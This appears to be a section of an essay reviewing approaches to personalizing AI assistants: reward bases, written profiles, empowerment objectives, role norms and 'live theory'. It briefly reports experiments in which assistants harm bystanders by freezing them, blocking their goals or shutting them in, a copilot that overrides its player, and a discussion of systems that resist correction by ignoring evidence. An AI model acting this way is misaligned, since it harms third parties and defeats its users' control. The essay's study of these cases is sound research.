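A small basis is most likely to leave out things that matter only to a few people, because it keeps whatever best predicts the choices of the people in the training data. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make a similar point in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, many of them on how AI systems can represent disagreement among people instead of averaging it away. Some systems combine several components, each representing a different perspective. They note that if a perspective is missing from every component, no weighting can recover it. The choice of answers to compare also limits what a system can learn. If none of the drafts Ana sees is warm, her choices cannot reveal that she wants warmth.

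### Whether a description captures what someone values

A description that predicts well can still be misinterpreted. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component inferred from people's choices need not correspond to a stable value, a community or a social group. They recommend checking whether it reappears in other samples of the data, works on new questions, and predicts more than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers would. Researchers who name a component after a value should also check the name with people.

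The names given to reward bases need checking, because different scales can produce the same predictions. Suppose the assistant gives Ana a weight of 0.6 for brevity and 0 for formality. If we replaced the two scales with "brevity plus formality" and "brevity minus formality" and gave her 0.3 on each, every prediction would stay the same, because 0.3 × (b + f) + 0.3 × (b − f) = 0.6 × b. On the first pair of scales she cares about one thing, and on the second she cares equally about two. When weights can take any value, as in the version by Eldagla and colleagues, we can't tell from her choices which description is correct. They therefore interpret only combined reward functions, which don't depend on the choice of scales. They interpret individual people's functions only for simulated people, and for real users they interpret only the function that everyone shares.

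Labeling a combined reward function with a word is also uncertain. To find the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to a concept such as "repetition" or "confidence", Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differ in that respect. They did this for six concepts, using two models with identical instructions. The average similarity between the two models' directions was 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For repetition it was −0.25, so the same reward function may appear to favor repetition when measured with one model's direction and to penalize it when measured with the other's.

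A person's choices may also reflect both a value and a superficial feature that happens to accompany it. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models pick up the value or the superficial feature. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between pairs of AI tools. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the styles were swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm wrote informally and the one that promotes justice wrote formally. A model that went by the user's value would always predict the tool that avoids harm, while random guessing would predict it half the time.

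Nine models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the choice that matched the underlying value 30% of the time on average. Whether they had seen 5 choices or 40 made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The test is deliberately extreme. Value and style always went together in the examples, so either could explain the user's choices equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value is not always reasonable. Newer models may also do better. But when the record left the user's reason open, these models usually predicted from the superficial one. How often they did so varied with the value, in a way that would matter to Ana. They predicted from tradition 51% of the time, the highest rate for any of the 11 values. The rate was among the lowest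 for fidelity, which includes keeping promises in the ethical theory it comes from.

An accurate label for someone's value may still leave out what they mean by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Some of them wanted the facts from all sides so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to science or to processes such as peer review. Still others wanted unpopular truths, or truths they believed political correctness suppresses. The profile "values truthfulness" would fit them all, but they might well disagree about which of two answers to a contested medical question is better.

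Many participants also attached conditions, such as that the system should never sound human unless someone asks it to. A single weight for sounding human cannot represent this condition, but a basis whose scores depend on the request might.

The percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, and when a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale attribute the disagreement partly to the coders' different but consistent readings of terms such as "helpful". However, the participants' own words clearly show that they defined truthfulness differently.

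The study also helps to interpret the results of Eldagla and colleagues, who used comparisons from the same PRISM participants. These participants wrote that they wanted different and sometimes opposite things, yet weights fitted to their choices revealed no personal preferences that improved prediction. Perhaps the answers they compared seldom differed in the ways they wrote about, or what they wrote had little influence on their choices. Either way, the lack of a measurable difference in their choices is weak evidence that they all want the same thing.

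### Bigger bases, free text and questions

The simplest reply from defenders of the second position is to enlarge the basis. If warmth is missing, developers can add a third scoring function, and in principle they could keep adding them until there are as many functions as numbers in the embedding. But estimating each extra weight takes more evidence about each person. Eldagla and colleagues tried bases of up to 20 functions and found no benefit from personal weights at any size. LoRe did worse with larger bases than with a single function.

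A more promising approach would be to look for people whom the basis describes badly. If Ana makes the same choice every time she sees a particular pair, and the model keeps predicting the opposite, chance is an unlikely explanation. Developers would then have reason to train a new basis that accounts for her comparisons. They would have to give her comparisons extra weight, or the choices of thousands of other people could outweigh them again.

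Free text needs no such retraining to take in something new. A profile can contain the sentence "keeps Friday evenings free because of a promise to her late father" even if nobody has designed a scale for promises. "Promise" and "father" are categories in the broad sense, but Ana can choose them herself and change them by editing a line. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people revise their profiles or write their own, and this would also let them decide what to disclose. (An accurate profile may still influence how someone sees herself, which is a separate concern.)

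Interpreting a written profile still depends on data from other people, however. The model that reads Ana's profile has learned from other people's profiles and ratings what a sentence like hers usually implies, and it may infer that she is devout and would rather not meet on religious holidays. Editing the profile helps only if she can also see what the assistant infers from it. Sorensen and colleagues expect worse predictions for people who hold values in ways not commonly put into words, and they tested only profiles in English.

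The remaining reply is to ask the person. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models did well when they were told which values were involved and only had to match them to options, so the models' difficulty seems to lie in inferring values from choices. Asking addresses that weakness. Edelman and colleagues are right that questions presuppose some theory of what matters, but open questions presuppose much less than a choice between two answers does. "Is there anything I should know about your Friday evenings?" assumes only that Friday evenings are unusual, which Ana's record already shows. In PRISM, participants answered a single open question with conditions and definitions that nobody had offered them as options. Answers such as "be truthful" would still need a follow-up question about what the person means.

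These replies make the second position much stronger, but they also change it. It originally held that enough evidence about a person makes categories unnecessary. In the missing-feature example, however, more evidence does not help until the system can add a feature that its designers left out. Describing a person individually therefore depends on whether she, or someone acting for her, can add to the features the system uses to describe her.

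Some people would rather not be described at all. In the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 12% of participants asked for some form of customization, but about 1% explicitly rejected personalization. One of them wrote that the system should not "change its behavior based on its interactions with me", an objection that a more accurate description would not address.

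## The case for helping people without modelling what they value

Some help does not depend on knowing what a person wants. If Ana's office door is stuck, an assistant that frees it has helped her, wherever she was going. Defenders of the third position argue that AI systems could give much more help of this kind. Such systems would not need to guess at people's values, and could help even those who don't want a system to describe them. Researchers have mainly proposed that a system could either increase people's control over what happens next or follow norms that suit its role, as a good secretary does.

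### Measuring how much a person can do

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. If the robot tries to infer her goal, it may wrongly settle on B and leave C shut. It could instead open both B and C, which lead to different places. Door A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C, so opening them would give her nowhere new to go.

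The quantity that this robot increases is empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. For a situation s, the formal definition is

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, S is the situation a fixed number of steps later, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about S. To find the maximum, we use the probabilities p(A) that make I largest, regardless of how she usually behaves.

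Suppose a person on a grid can stay where she is or move one square up, down, left or right. In the middle of an empty grid, she can choose which of five squares to be on after one step, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, she can choose from three squares, which gives about 1.6 bits. If boxes fill both squares next to the corner, she can only stay, so her empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. A robot that moves one box away raises it to 1 bit, without knowing whether she wants to leave. If the floor were so slippery that chance alone decided where she ended up, her empowerment would be 0 however many squares she might reach.

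### From grid worlds to language models

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where blocks hemmed in a simulated person and a robot could move the blocks. They compared a robot that maximized her empowerment with robots that inferred her goal from her movements. When she started in the center and the robot had to choose between her true goal and one other candidate, goal inference always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not on the list and to 50% when every square was a candidate. Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on her goal, because she then waited beside the block and gave the robot no further evidence. The robot that maximized her empowerment succeeded every time, but she needed 4.8 steps.

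They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could alter the player's commands. It was rewarded for landing in the right place but was not given the location. Du and colleagues added a small bonus based on how much the lander's final position varied across ten random simulations, a rough substitute for empowerment. The copilot learned to steady the craft, and successful landings rose from 17% to 33%. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The copilot was also not entirely neutral about goals, since its ordinary reward treated landing as every player's goal.

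Random simulations become unreliable in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and calculates the mutual information from how the person actually behaves. After the robot has moved one box, the person in the corner has an effective empowerment of 1 bit if she leaves half the time and about 0.47 bits if she leaves nine times in ten. If she always leaves, it is 0, because her action is then completely predictable.

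The method learns this quantity from experience. It trains neural networks to estimate which future situations are likely, once with knowledge of the person's current action and once without it. (Researchers call such learned summaries of where a situation tends to lead successor features.) The robot's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates:

log [P(future | situation, action) / P(future | situation)]

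On a grid with two obstacles, the new method did about as well as the one from 2020. With more obstacles it did much better, while the older method did worse than a robot that moved at random. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the new method scored 91 in a cramped room. A random partner scored 69, a method that inferred the reward scored 39, and the 2020 method scored 5. The scores were much closer in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the new method scored 8.4 and the others about 6 each. The assistant had learned to follow its partner's lead there. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. The partner was a program that imitated human play, so these experiments don't show how real people would respond.

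In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that writing predictable code gives a person little influence over the result, so an assistant should write that code and stop where the program could continue in several ways.

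Their method, Empower, starts from existing programs and cuts each one at a random point. A pre-trained language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation of i tokens for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

which means that the whole continuation has a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose this threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.86, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.34. The assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

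Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on 4,138 contest problems and another language model's attempted solutions to them. The same model then played the programmer on 554 test problems. The baselines included untrained assistants, with and without a length limit, and assistants trained to suggest 10, 20 or a random number of tokens. With the Llama assistant, Empower more than doubled the simulated programmer's success rate compared with the best baseline.

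In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two programming problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the Empower assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of the Empower assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from the Empower assistant.

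This is decent evidence that programmers prefer an assistant that stops at uncertain points to one that stops after a fixed length. But the study was small, and it did not test an assistant that tried to infer what the programmer wanted or one that asked. Ellis and colleagues object to asking because it interrupts people. That concern is reasonable when someone is typing code, but less so when a decision will affect them for months.

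### What empowerment takes for granted

These methods avoid one serious difficulty for value learning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system can't infer what Ana wants from her behavior without assuming something about her mistakes. A system that increases her empowerment doesn't need that assumption, because it has to know what she can do and what would result, but not which of her actions are mistakes.

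Someone must still list the possible actions and decide which outcomes count as different. Suppose Ana's assistant can keep open either three meeting slots on Friday evening or two on Monday morning. The original definition of empowerment gives the Friday slots log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the Monday slots 1 bit, so the assistant keeps the Friday slots, even though Ana never takes a slot on a Friday evening. Effective empowerment handles this case better, because it counts the Friday slots as 0 bits and the Monday slots as 1 bit if she uses each half the time. But the assistant needs a record of Ana's behavior to calculate this, so it still has a model of her habits, though not of her values. And if it tracks only which meetings take place, keeping a promise is not among the outcomes it can help her bring about.

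A mathematical guarantee for effective empowerment also relies on an assumption about people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward that people achieve, β describes how reliably they choose better actions, and e is about 2.718. Raising E therefore raises a floor under J. But J is an average over goals spread evenly across everything that could happen, whereas the goals of real employees cluster. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person, who may have one of the goals that the assistant's actions make harder to reach.

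The language-model version relies more directly on comparison with other people, because it treats text as obvious when a model of typical writing gives it a high probability. Suppose Ana's assistant is helping her reply to a dinner invitation for Friday. The model gives "Thanks for the invitation" a probability of 0.97, followed by "I'd love to come" at 0.85, since most people who start that way accept. Their joint probability is about 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold, so the assistant suggests both. Accepting may be a formality for most people, but it is the only decision Ana has to make in this message. A model given her earlier replies might predict a refusal, but only by learning something about her in particular.

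The designers also choose how predictable a continuation has to be. In Ellis and colleagues' main simulations, η was 0.32, so a suggestion needed a probability of about 80%. In their study with real programmers, η was 4, so a suggestion needed only about 6%. They chose this setting because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. With the required probability this low, the assistant will often continue past a point where the person might have gone another way.

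None of this imposes a category on Ana as long as she can ignore the suggestion and keep typing. But Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that automatically take actions the person would predictably have taken. Such an agent might accept the dinner invitation before Ana has seen it.

### What happens to everyone else

An assistant that keeps one person's options open may close off someone else's. If Chloe's assistant reserves the best meeting rooms in case she needs them, Ben has fewer to choose from. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulation with a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid. The assistant could move boxes that blocked the other two, and it learned to help only the user. Yang and colleagues then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant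 that acted at random.

They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
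| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes harmed the bystander by standing on its goal for the rest of the episode. Assistants that could move any box sometimes left the bystander shut in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximized empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to interfere.

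Empowerment therefore did less harm to bystanders than goal inference, at least when the assistant was powerful. With the two weaker sets of abilities, the differences could be due to chance. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. The comparison with a random assistant may be too lenient, because a random assistant presumably freezes the bystander now and then too.

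An obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the others. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. With many bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do, and someone would have to decide how much each person's empowerment counts. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses how to weigh people's empowerment by proposing an objective based on a fair aggregate of power across people and over time. Any such formula requires a judgment about how to compare one person's loss of control with another's gain, even if it doesn't mention what either of them values.

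### When someone wants fewer options

People often limit their own options on purpose. Ana made her promise to her father to rule out working on Friday evenings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the larger example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to far fewer places on vacation. An assistant that maximized their empowerment might try to prevent this. The copilot that hovered had the same fault, because the players wanted to land even though landing ends the game and removes every further option.

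Proponents can reply that effective empowerment depends on what people do and so favors the futures they want over all possible futures. This helps with options that a person never uses, such as Ana's Friday slots, but it helps less with the couple. If they used to choose among eight equally likely destinations and now choose between two, that choice has dropped from 3 bits to 1. Unless parenthood gives them enough new choices to make up the difference, the assistant still counts the child as a loss. Anyone who reliably keeps a commitment will also look less empowered, because their behavior is predictable.

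A different reply is to redefine power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures people's ability to bring about any condition they might want. It doesn't try to learn which conditions they do want, because preferences change and observers cannot fully identify them. Being a parent is presumably a condition people might want, so an assistant that made it harder for the couple to become parents would reduce their power. But parenthood also rules out other conditions, and an assistant that ignores what the couple want has no reason to give parenthood more weight than those.

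Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best objective when a system can infer someone's goal accurately, and they suggest combining the two. This would probably work better, but it gives up on helping people without modeling their goals. The most convincing reply is to limit what the assistant does. An assistant that only suggests predictable text and leaves the rest to the person cannot prevent her from making a commitment, so it needs no view on whether fewer options would be good for her.

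### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the second proposal, that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. This doesn't require a measure of how many options are good for people. They argue that satisfying the user's preferences is the wrong target for a system that will help someone for years, because her preferences will change. If they change because she learns new facts, the system could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But preferences also change when people drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to oppressive circumstances. In those cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Averaging over her past, present and future selves would require a weight for each. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that her preferences can't determine which of her preferences to serve, so the system needs some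 other standard.

Proponents of helping people without modelling what they value think developers already do this, although developers describe it differently. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which differs from whether they would personally want it. The resulting reward model therefore represents a standard for good answers, and the raters' judgments are evidence about that standard.

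Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest norms for a general-purpose assistant. It should be uncertain about what its user wants, and should not carry conclusions from one context into another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice rather than pretend to know which is best. It should respect her values, which may take priority over her immediate request. It should also let those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. Finally, it should respect other people, for example by refusing to harm them on her behalf.

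These norms would deal with several of the problems described so far. Ana's assistant would not be allowed to draw conclusions about her availability on religious holidays from her silence on Fridays. The couple's assistant would not try to talk them out of having a child, and Chloe's would have to consider Ben before it reserved every room.

However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant guided by these norms must still learn each user's preferences, which they treat as separate from learning how to help in light of them. An assistant cannot respect Ana's values without some idea of what they are. Their proposal therefore changes the assistant's goal more than the information it needs.

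### Who sets the norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its norms, with different norms for different roles, rather than have their preferences added up. The aim is a set of standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers favors the chatbot, but an agreement might give the stories' writers a veto, because respecting them requires taking their ownership seriously. For judgments about harm, developers might similarly give more weight to the people most at risk.

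Helping people without modelling what they value has practical advantages. People with very different values can agree on a short list of rules more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes, and rival companies may accept rules that benefit all of them. Where a system has little effect on others, people who disagree can each use one with their own settings.

Often the affected people won't have negotiated an agreement, or their agreement won't cover the case at hand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could then follow the norms that people would have agreed to. But working out those norms requires a model of what people value and would accept, so the problem of modelling values returns, now for the whole group instead of for each user. If a language model predicts the norms, it will rely on what it has learned about people in general.

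Many role norms are also written for a standard client. "Answer colleagues promptly" is a good rule for an assistant whose client wants to seem responsive, but a bad one for Ana's assistant on a Friday evening. Rules that restrict the assistant depend less on what the client values. "Do not share drafts without permission" protects Ana whatever she cares about, and "ask before declining a meeting" requires only that she prefer an interruption to a mistake. Published norms also have an advantage over clusters and hidden scores, because Ana can read them and object. She may still be unable to change a norm alone, since a shared norm is meant to be outside any one person's control.

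Designers could reduce this problem by writing exceptions into the norms, such as "respect the client's religious and family commitments". The assistant would then have to decide whether a nonreligious client's promise to a dead father counts as such a commitment. Applying any norm to Ana, however detailed, takes a judgment about her that the norm does not supply.

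## The case for responsiveness without fixed representations

Ana's assistant can follow a rule such as "respect the client's religious and family commitments" only if it can tell that her promise to her late father is one of them. Nobody can list every such case beforehand. Defenders of the fourth position conclude that the assistant should pay attention to Ana at the time instead of relying on a general scheme for describing people. The main statements of this view come from Sahil, an AI safety researcher who publishes under that single name, and from Groundless, a community that develops his approach, which he calls live theory.

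### Why general schemes seemed necessary

In a summary of his claims, Sahil says that people have so far handled large numbers of cases by copying a fixed structure, such as a website's code. They spread theories the same way, by writing a shared pattern as a formula with variables and letting others substitute their own values. He expects a short period in which AI remains only mildly creative but becomes much cheaper, faster and more reliable. It could then turn informal instructions into whatever structure a particular case needs, when someone needs it, without anyone having to find out what all the cases have in common.

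Sahil compares this to the change from the telegraph to video calls. Both send messages over a distance, but lower cost and delay let children do all their schooling remotely, which few people who knew only the telegraph would have planned for. The argument depends on attention to particular cases becoming easy to provide, not on AI staying mildly creative.

Groundless illustrates the idea with invitations to a conference. The old method is a template that begins "Dear", followed by a blank for the first name, while the new one is a prompt from which a language model writes a different email to each person. Suppose Ana's employer is inviting the staff to a party on a Friday evening. A template with blanks for name, department and dietary needs can adapt to her in only those three respects. An organizer could instead write "tell people what is likely to matter to them, and make it easy to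 decline". If Ana is busy on Friday evenings, her email might then mention that there is also a lunch that day, even though nobody designed a blank for that conflict.

Groundless acknowledges that someone still has to collect facts about each recipient. If the facts about Ana don't mention her Fridays, the model must ignore them or guess from what it has learned about other people. The assumptions have moved from the template into the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes. The theorems on learning without assumptions apply there too. Ana could see that a template had no place for her reason, but she can't read the weights. But the model can draw far more distinctions than three blanks allow, and the organizer doesn't have to choose among them in advance.

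Groundless proposes treating theoretical concepts the same way. Nobody has found one formal definition of "deception" that suits every AI system. A researcher would therefore write the insight informally, as a "theory-prompt", and AI would combine it with information about a particular setting to produce a definition for that setting.

### Co-agency and networks of care

*What, if not agency?* (Demski, 2025) tries to explain Sahil's project to people who have struggled with it. Abram Demski describes the result as somewhere between his own thinking and Sahil's. He contrasts two pictures of what AI could be. In the usual picture, a general intelligence thrives almost anywhere you put it. In the other, a system has "co-agency", meaning that almost anyone you put in it thrives. He compares the first to a robot superhero who fixes everything and the second to a robotic exosuit that lets its wearer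 become the superhero.

This resembles the proposal to increase people's empowerment, but Demski offers no quantity to maximize. His main practical example is "soloware", software that someone makes for their own use with the help of AI. Ana might make a message tool that has a rule about Friday evenings, written in her own words, instead of a general availability setting. Demski thinks that even perfect software for a typical user would leave a lot of room for such improvements. One reader replied that in many places they simply want the AI to do things for them, and Ana may likewise not want to design her own message tool.

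Demski also questions whether any one participant has to understand what a person needs. When someone has an infection, the immune system attacks it before the person notices. If it gets worse, the person treats it, then family members help, then doctors. When someone drives on the wrong side of the road, passengers yell, other drivers honk and eventually the police arrive. He calls this a network of care, and suggests that AI developers should aim to keep such networks healthy.

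In Ana's office, the assistant wouldn't have to know about her father if Chloe knew and could see and cancel a meeting it had booked for Friday evening. This is a good answer to the claim that a helpful system must itself learn what a person values. But Demski says networks of care can be fooled, overpowered, outrun or avoided. An assistant that accepts an invitation within a second may outrun Chloe. Everyone in a network can also make the same mistake. If Ana's manager, her colleagues and her assistant all believe she is burned out, each of them will try to help, and she'll have to correct them all.

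### Levinas and Murdoch on seeing another person

The philosophical case for the fourth position is much older than language models. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Emmanuel Levinas argued that Western philosophy had mostly tried to understand other people by reducing them to concepts the thinker already has. On his account, a person who faces me always exceeds my idea of her. She can speak, and what she says may contradict what I have just concluded about her. He also held that she has a claim on me before I have understood her.

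If Levinas is right, improving the assistant's description of Ana can't be enough, however many scales or sentences it contains. She must also be able to contradict it and have the assistant take her word over it. This view concerns how much authority descriptions should have, and doesn't imply that an assistant could do without them.

Iris Murdoch gives a more detailed example in "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother-in-law thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes rude and always tiresomely juvenile, yet behaves beautifully towards her. Murdoch supposes that the young couple have emigrated or that the wife has died, so that any change takes place only in the mother-in-law's mind. The mother-in-law then reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually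 she comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile.

In Murdoch's example, a mother-in-law comes to see her daughter-in-law as "youthful" rather than "juvenile" without any new evidence. A system that revises its estimates only when data arrive would still have its original estimate. She changes the words she is willing to use because she suspects her own motives. But "youthful" applies to many people, just as "juvenile" does. The example therefore supports replacing the categories we use for someone, but not the idea that we could see a person justly without any categories.

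New words are not necessarily better. Murdoch admits that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself, and stipulates that in her example the mother-in-law is moved by love or justice. An assistant that redescribed Ana as "devoted" instead of "burned out" might only have replaced a wrong label with a kinder one. But unlike the mother-in-law, whose daughter-in-law is far away or dead, the assistant can ask Ana whether the new description is right.

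### Three strengths of the claim

"Without fixed representations" could mean that a system keeps no profile of Ana between conversations, that it keeps a profile but doesn't limit it to a fixed vocabulary, or that it has no representation of her at all.

The engineering precedent for doing without representations is a series of robots that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) describes one of them, Herbert, which wandered around offices collecting soda cans. One part of the robot drove it up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Brooks argued that a robot does not need an internal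 model of the world if it senses the world often enough.

Herbert's sensors could detect its cans, but Ana's promise concerns a man who has died and Fridays that haven't happened yet, which no sensor can detect. Her assistant could ask her about every message, but then she would be doing its work. A language model also can't do without representations, because it turns text into internal activations before it produces an answer, and researchers have found information about users in those activations. So the strongest version of the claim can't be true of an assistant that uses a language model.

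Keeping no profile is easier. The employer could have the software delete everything when a conversation ends, which would presumably please the few people in PRISM who rejected personalization, but this would also delete Ana's corrections. Live theory doesn't require such deletion. Sahil's own plans for interfaces include recording people's data to tailor the software to them, with privacy protections, and storing notes that the software brings back when they become relevant.

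Sahil's texts fit best with the remaining version, that a system should have no fixed vocabulary. He wants theories that can adapt in more ways than their variables and parameters allow. In a comment on whether AI systems have beliefs, he rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that we credit them with "quasi-beliefs" when we can interpret their behavior as showing beliefs. He thinks a single hedged term hides how differently the systems behave in different settings. He would prefer a separate label for each context and an understanding of what does and doesn't follow from that label there. For Ana, the assistant might have one label for her Friday silences and draw no conclusion from it about holidays.

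Each separate label has less evidence behind it. In the earlier example of pooling, 36 observations gave Ana's own behavior a weight of 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.9, and the group average got the rest. If the assistant divides the same observations equally among 12 contexts and treats each context separately, her behavior gets a weight of only 3 / (3 + 4), or about 0.43, in each. The assistant would then rely more on other people's behavior than it did before. To avoid this, it has to judge which of Ana's contexts resemble one another. Sahil would leave that judgment to machine intelligence, so the result depends on what the machine has learned about resemblance.

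Keeping a score up to date does not satisfy any of the three versions. Suppose the assistant gives Ana 0.8 on a scale of how much she keeps work out of her private life, and moves the score a tenth of the way towards each new observation. If she answers one work message on a Friday night, which counts as 0, the score becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. The assistant still stores a number about her, the number still represents her, and the assistant's designers still chose the scale. Even if the score keeps changing for years, the updates give Ana no way to say that the scale measures the wrong thing.

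The same is true of what some writers call dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system keeps pursuing what people wanted when developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned one pursues whatever they want now. If Ana's colleagues come to care less about output and more about time with their families, only the dynamic system will change with them. But it may still measure every change on the scales it started with. It also needs a way to decide which current wish counts. At nine on a Friday evening, with a client in trouble, Ana may badly want to open her messages and also want to keep her promise. A system that follows her strongest wish at that moment will help her break the promise.

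### What a language model would have to do

An assistant without a fixed vocabulary would need several other features before we could call it responsive to Ana. Most current assistants combine a language model, whose weights don't change during use, with a context, the text the model works from when it writes a reply. Many also have a memory, a store of notes that the software copies into the context.

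The descriptions the assistant uses should come from Ana, and she should be able to replace them. An editable memory makes this possible, but it has the same limit as a written profile. The model's inferences from her note depend on its weights, which she can't edit. She can add a line saying the promise has nothing to do with religion, but only after she notices the wrong inference.

The assistant's own interpretations should lapse unless something renews them. A guess that appears only in the context disappears when the conversation ends. Developers could also put an expiry date on any guess the model writes to memory, so that "seems tired this month" is gone by the next. Deleting a guess doesn't stop the model from making it again, because a model with the same weights will tend to reach the same conclusion if it sees the same record of Fridays. Guesses should therefore expire while Ana's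 corrections stay until she removes them, and the software has to track which is which.

It is harder to detect that a case fits none of the available descriptions. Suppose the assistant considers only two explanations, that Ana is religious (with a starting probability of 0.6) and that she is burned out (0.4). The first gives a 95% chance that she ignores her messages on a given Friday night, and the second gives 90%. After she has done so on 50 Fridays in a row, the odds in favor of "religious" are

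(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.95 / 0.90)^50 ≈ 22

which is a probability of about 96%. The assistant has become very confident although both explanations are wrong, because it compared them only with each other.

A better test would be whether either explanation predicts well by itself. If Ana accepts meetings on religious holidays and works energetically from Monday to Thursday, both have failed, and the assistant has grounds to look for another explanation. Unlike a set of fixed scales, a language model can suggest "a private commitment" even though nobody listed it, but the software has to prompt the model to look for alternatives.

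Sahil describes a related danger in the summary of a planned essay. He argues that a system can resist correction without being strongly attached to its goal, because it never attends to what it doesn't treat as meaningful. He adds that such a system has no motive to widen what it attends to. An assistant for which Ana's reasons don't matter could therefore receive all the evidence against its explanations and never use it. Attention that takes little effort helps only with things the system has some reason to attend to.

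When in doubt, the assistant should stick to actions that Ana can reverse. This depends less on the language model than on the software around it, which can let the model draft a refusal but not send it. Designers might want the assistant to ask only when it is unsure. Suppose that wrongly declining a meeting causes Ana 10 units of trouble and a question causes her 0.5. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 5%. In the example above, the assistant puts the chance that she isn't religious at about 4%. If it assumes that religious people decline meetings on religious holidays, it will decline without asking. A rule that relies on the assistant's confidence fails when the assistant is confidently wrong, so some actions should require Ana's approval however sure the assistant is.

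Even what counts as reversible depends on the person. Most of the staff can make up for working one Friday evening by leaving early the next week, but Ana would have to break her promise, and she can't make up for that. The assistant would have to learn this from her before it could tell which of its actions were safe to try.

### Sensitivity in whose service

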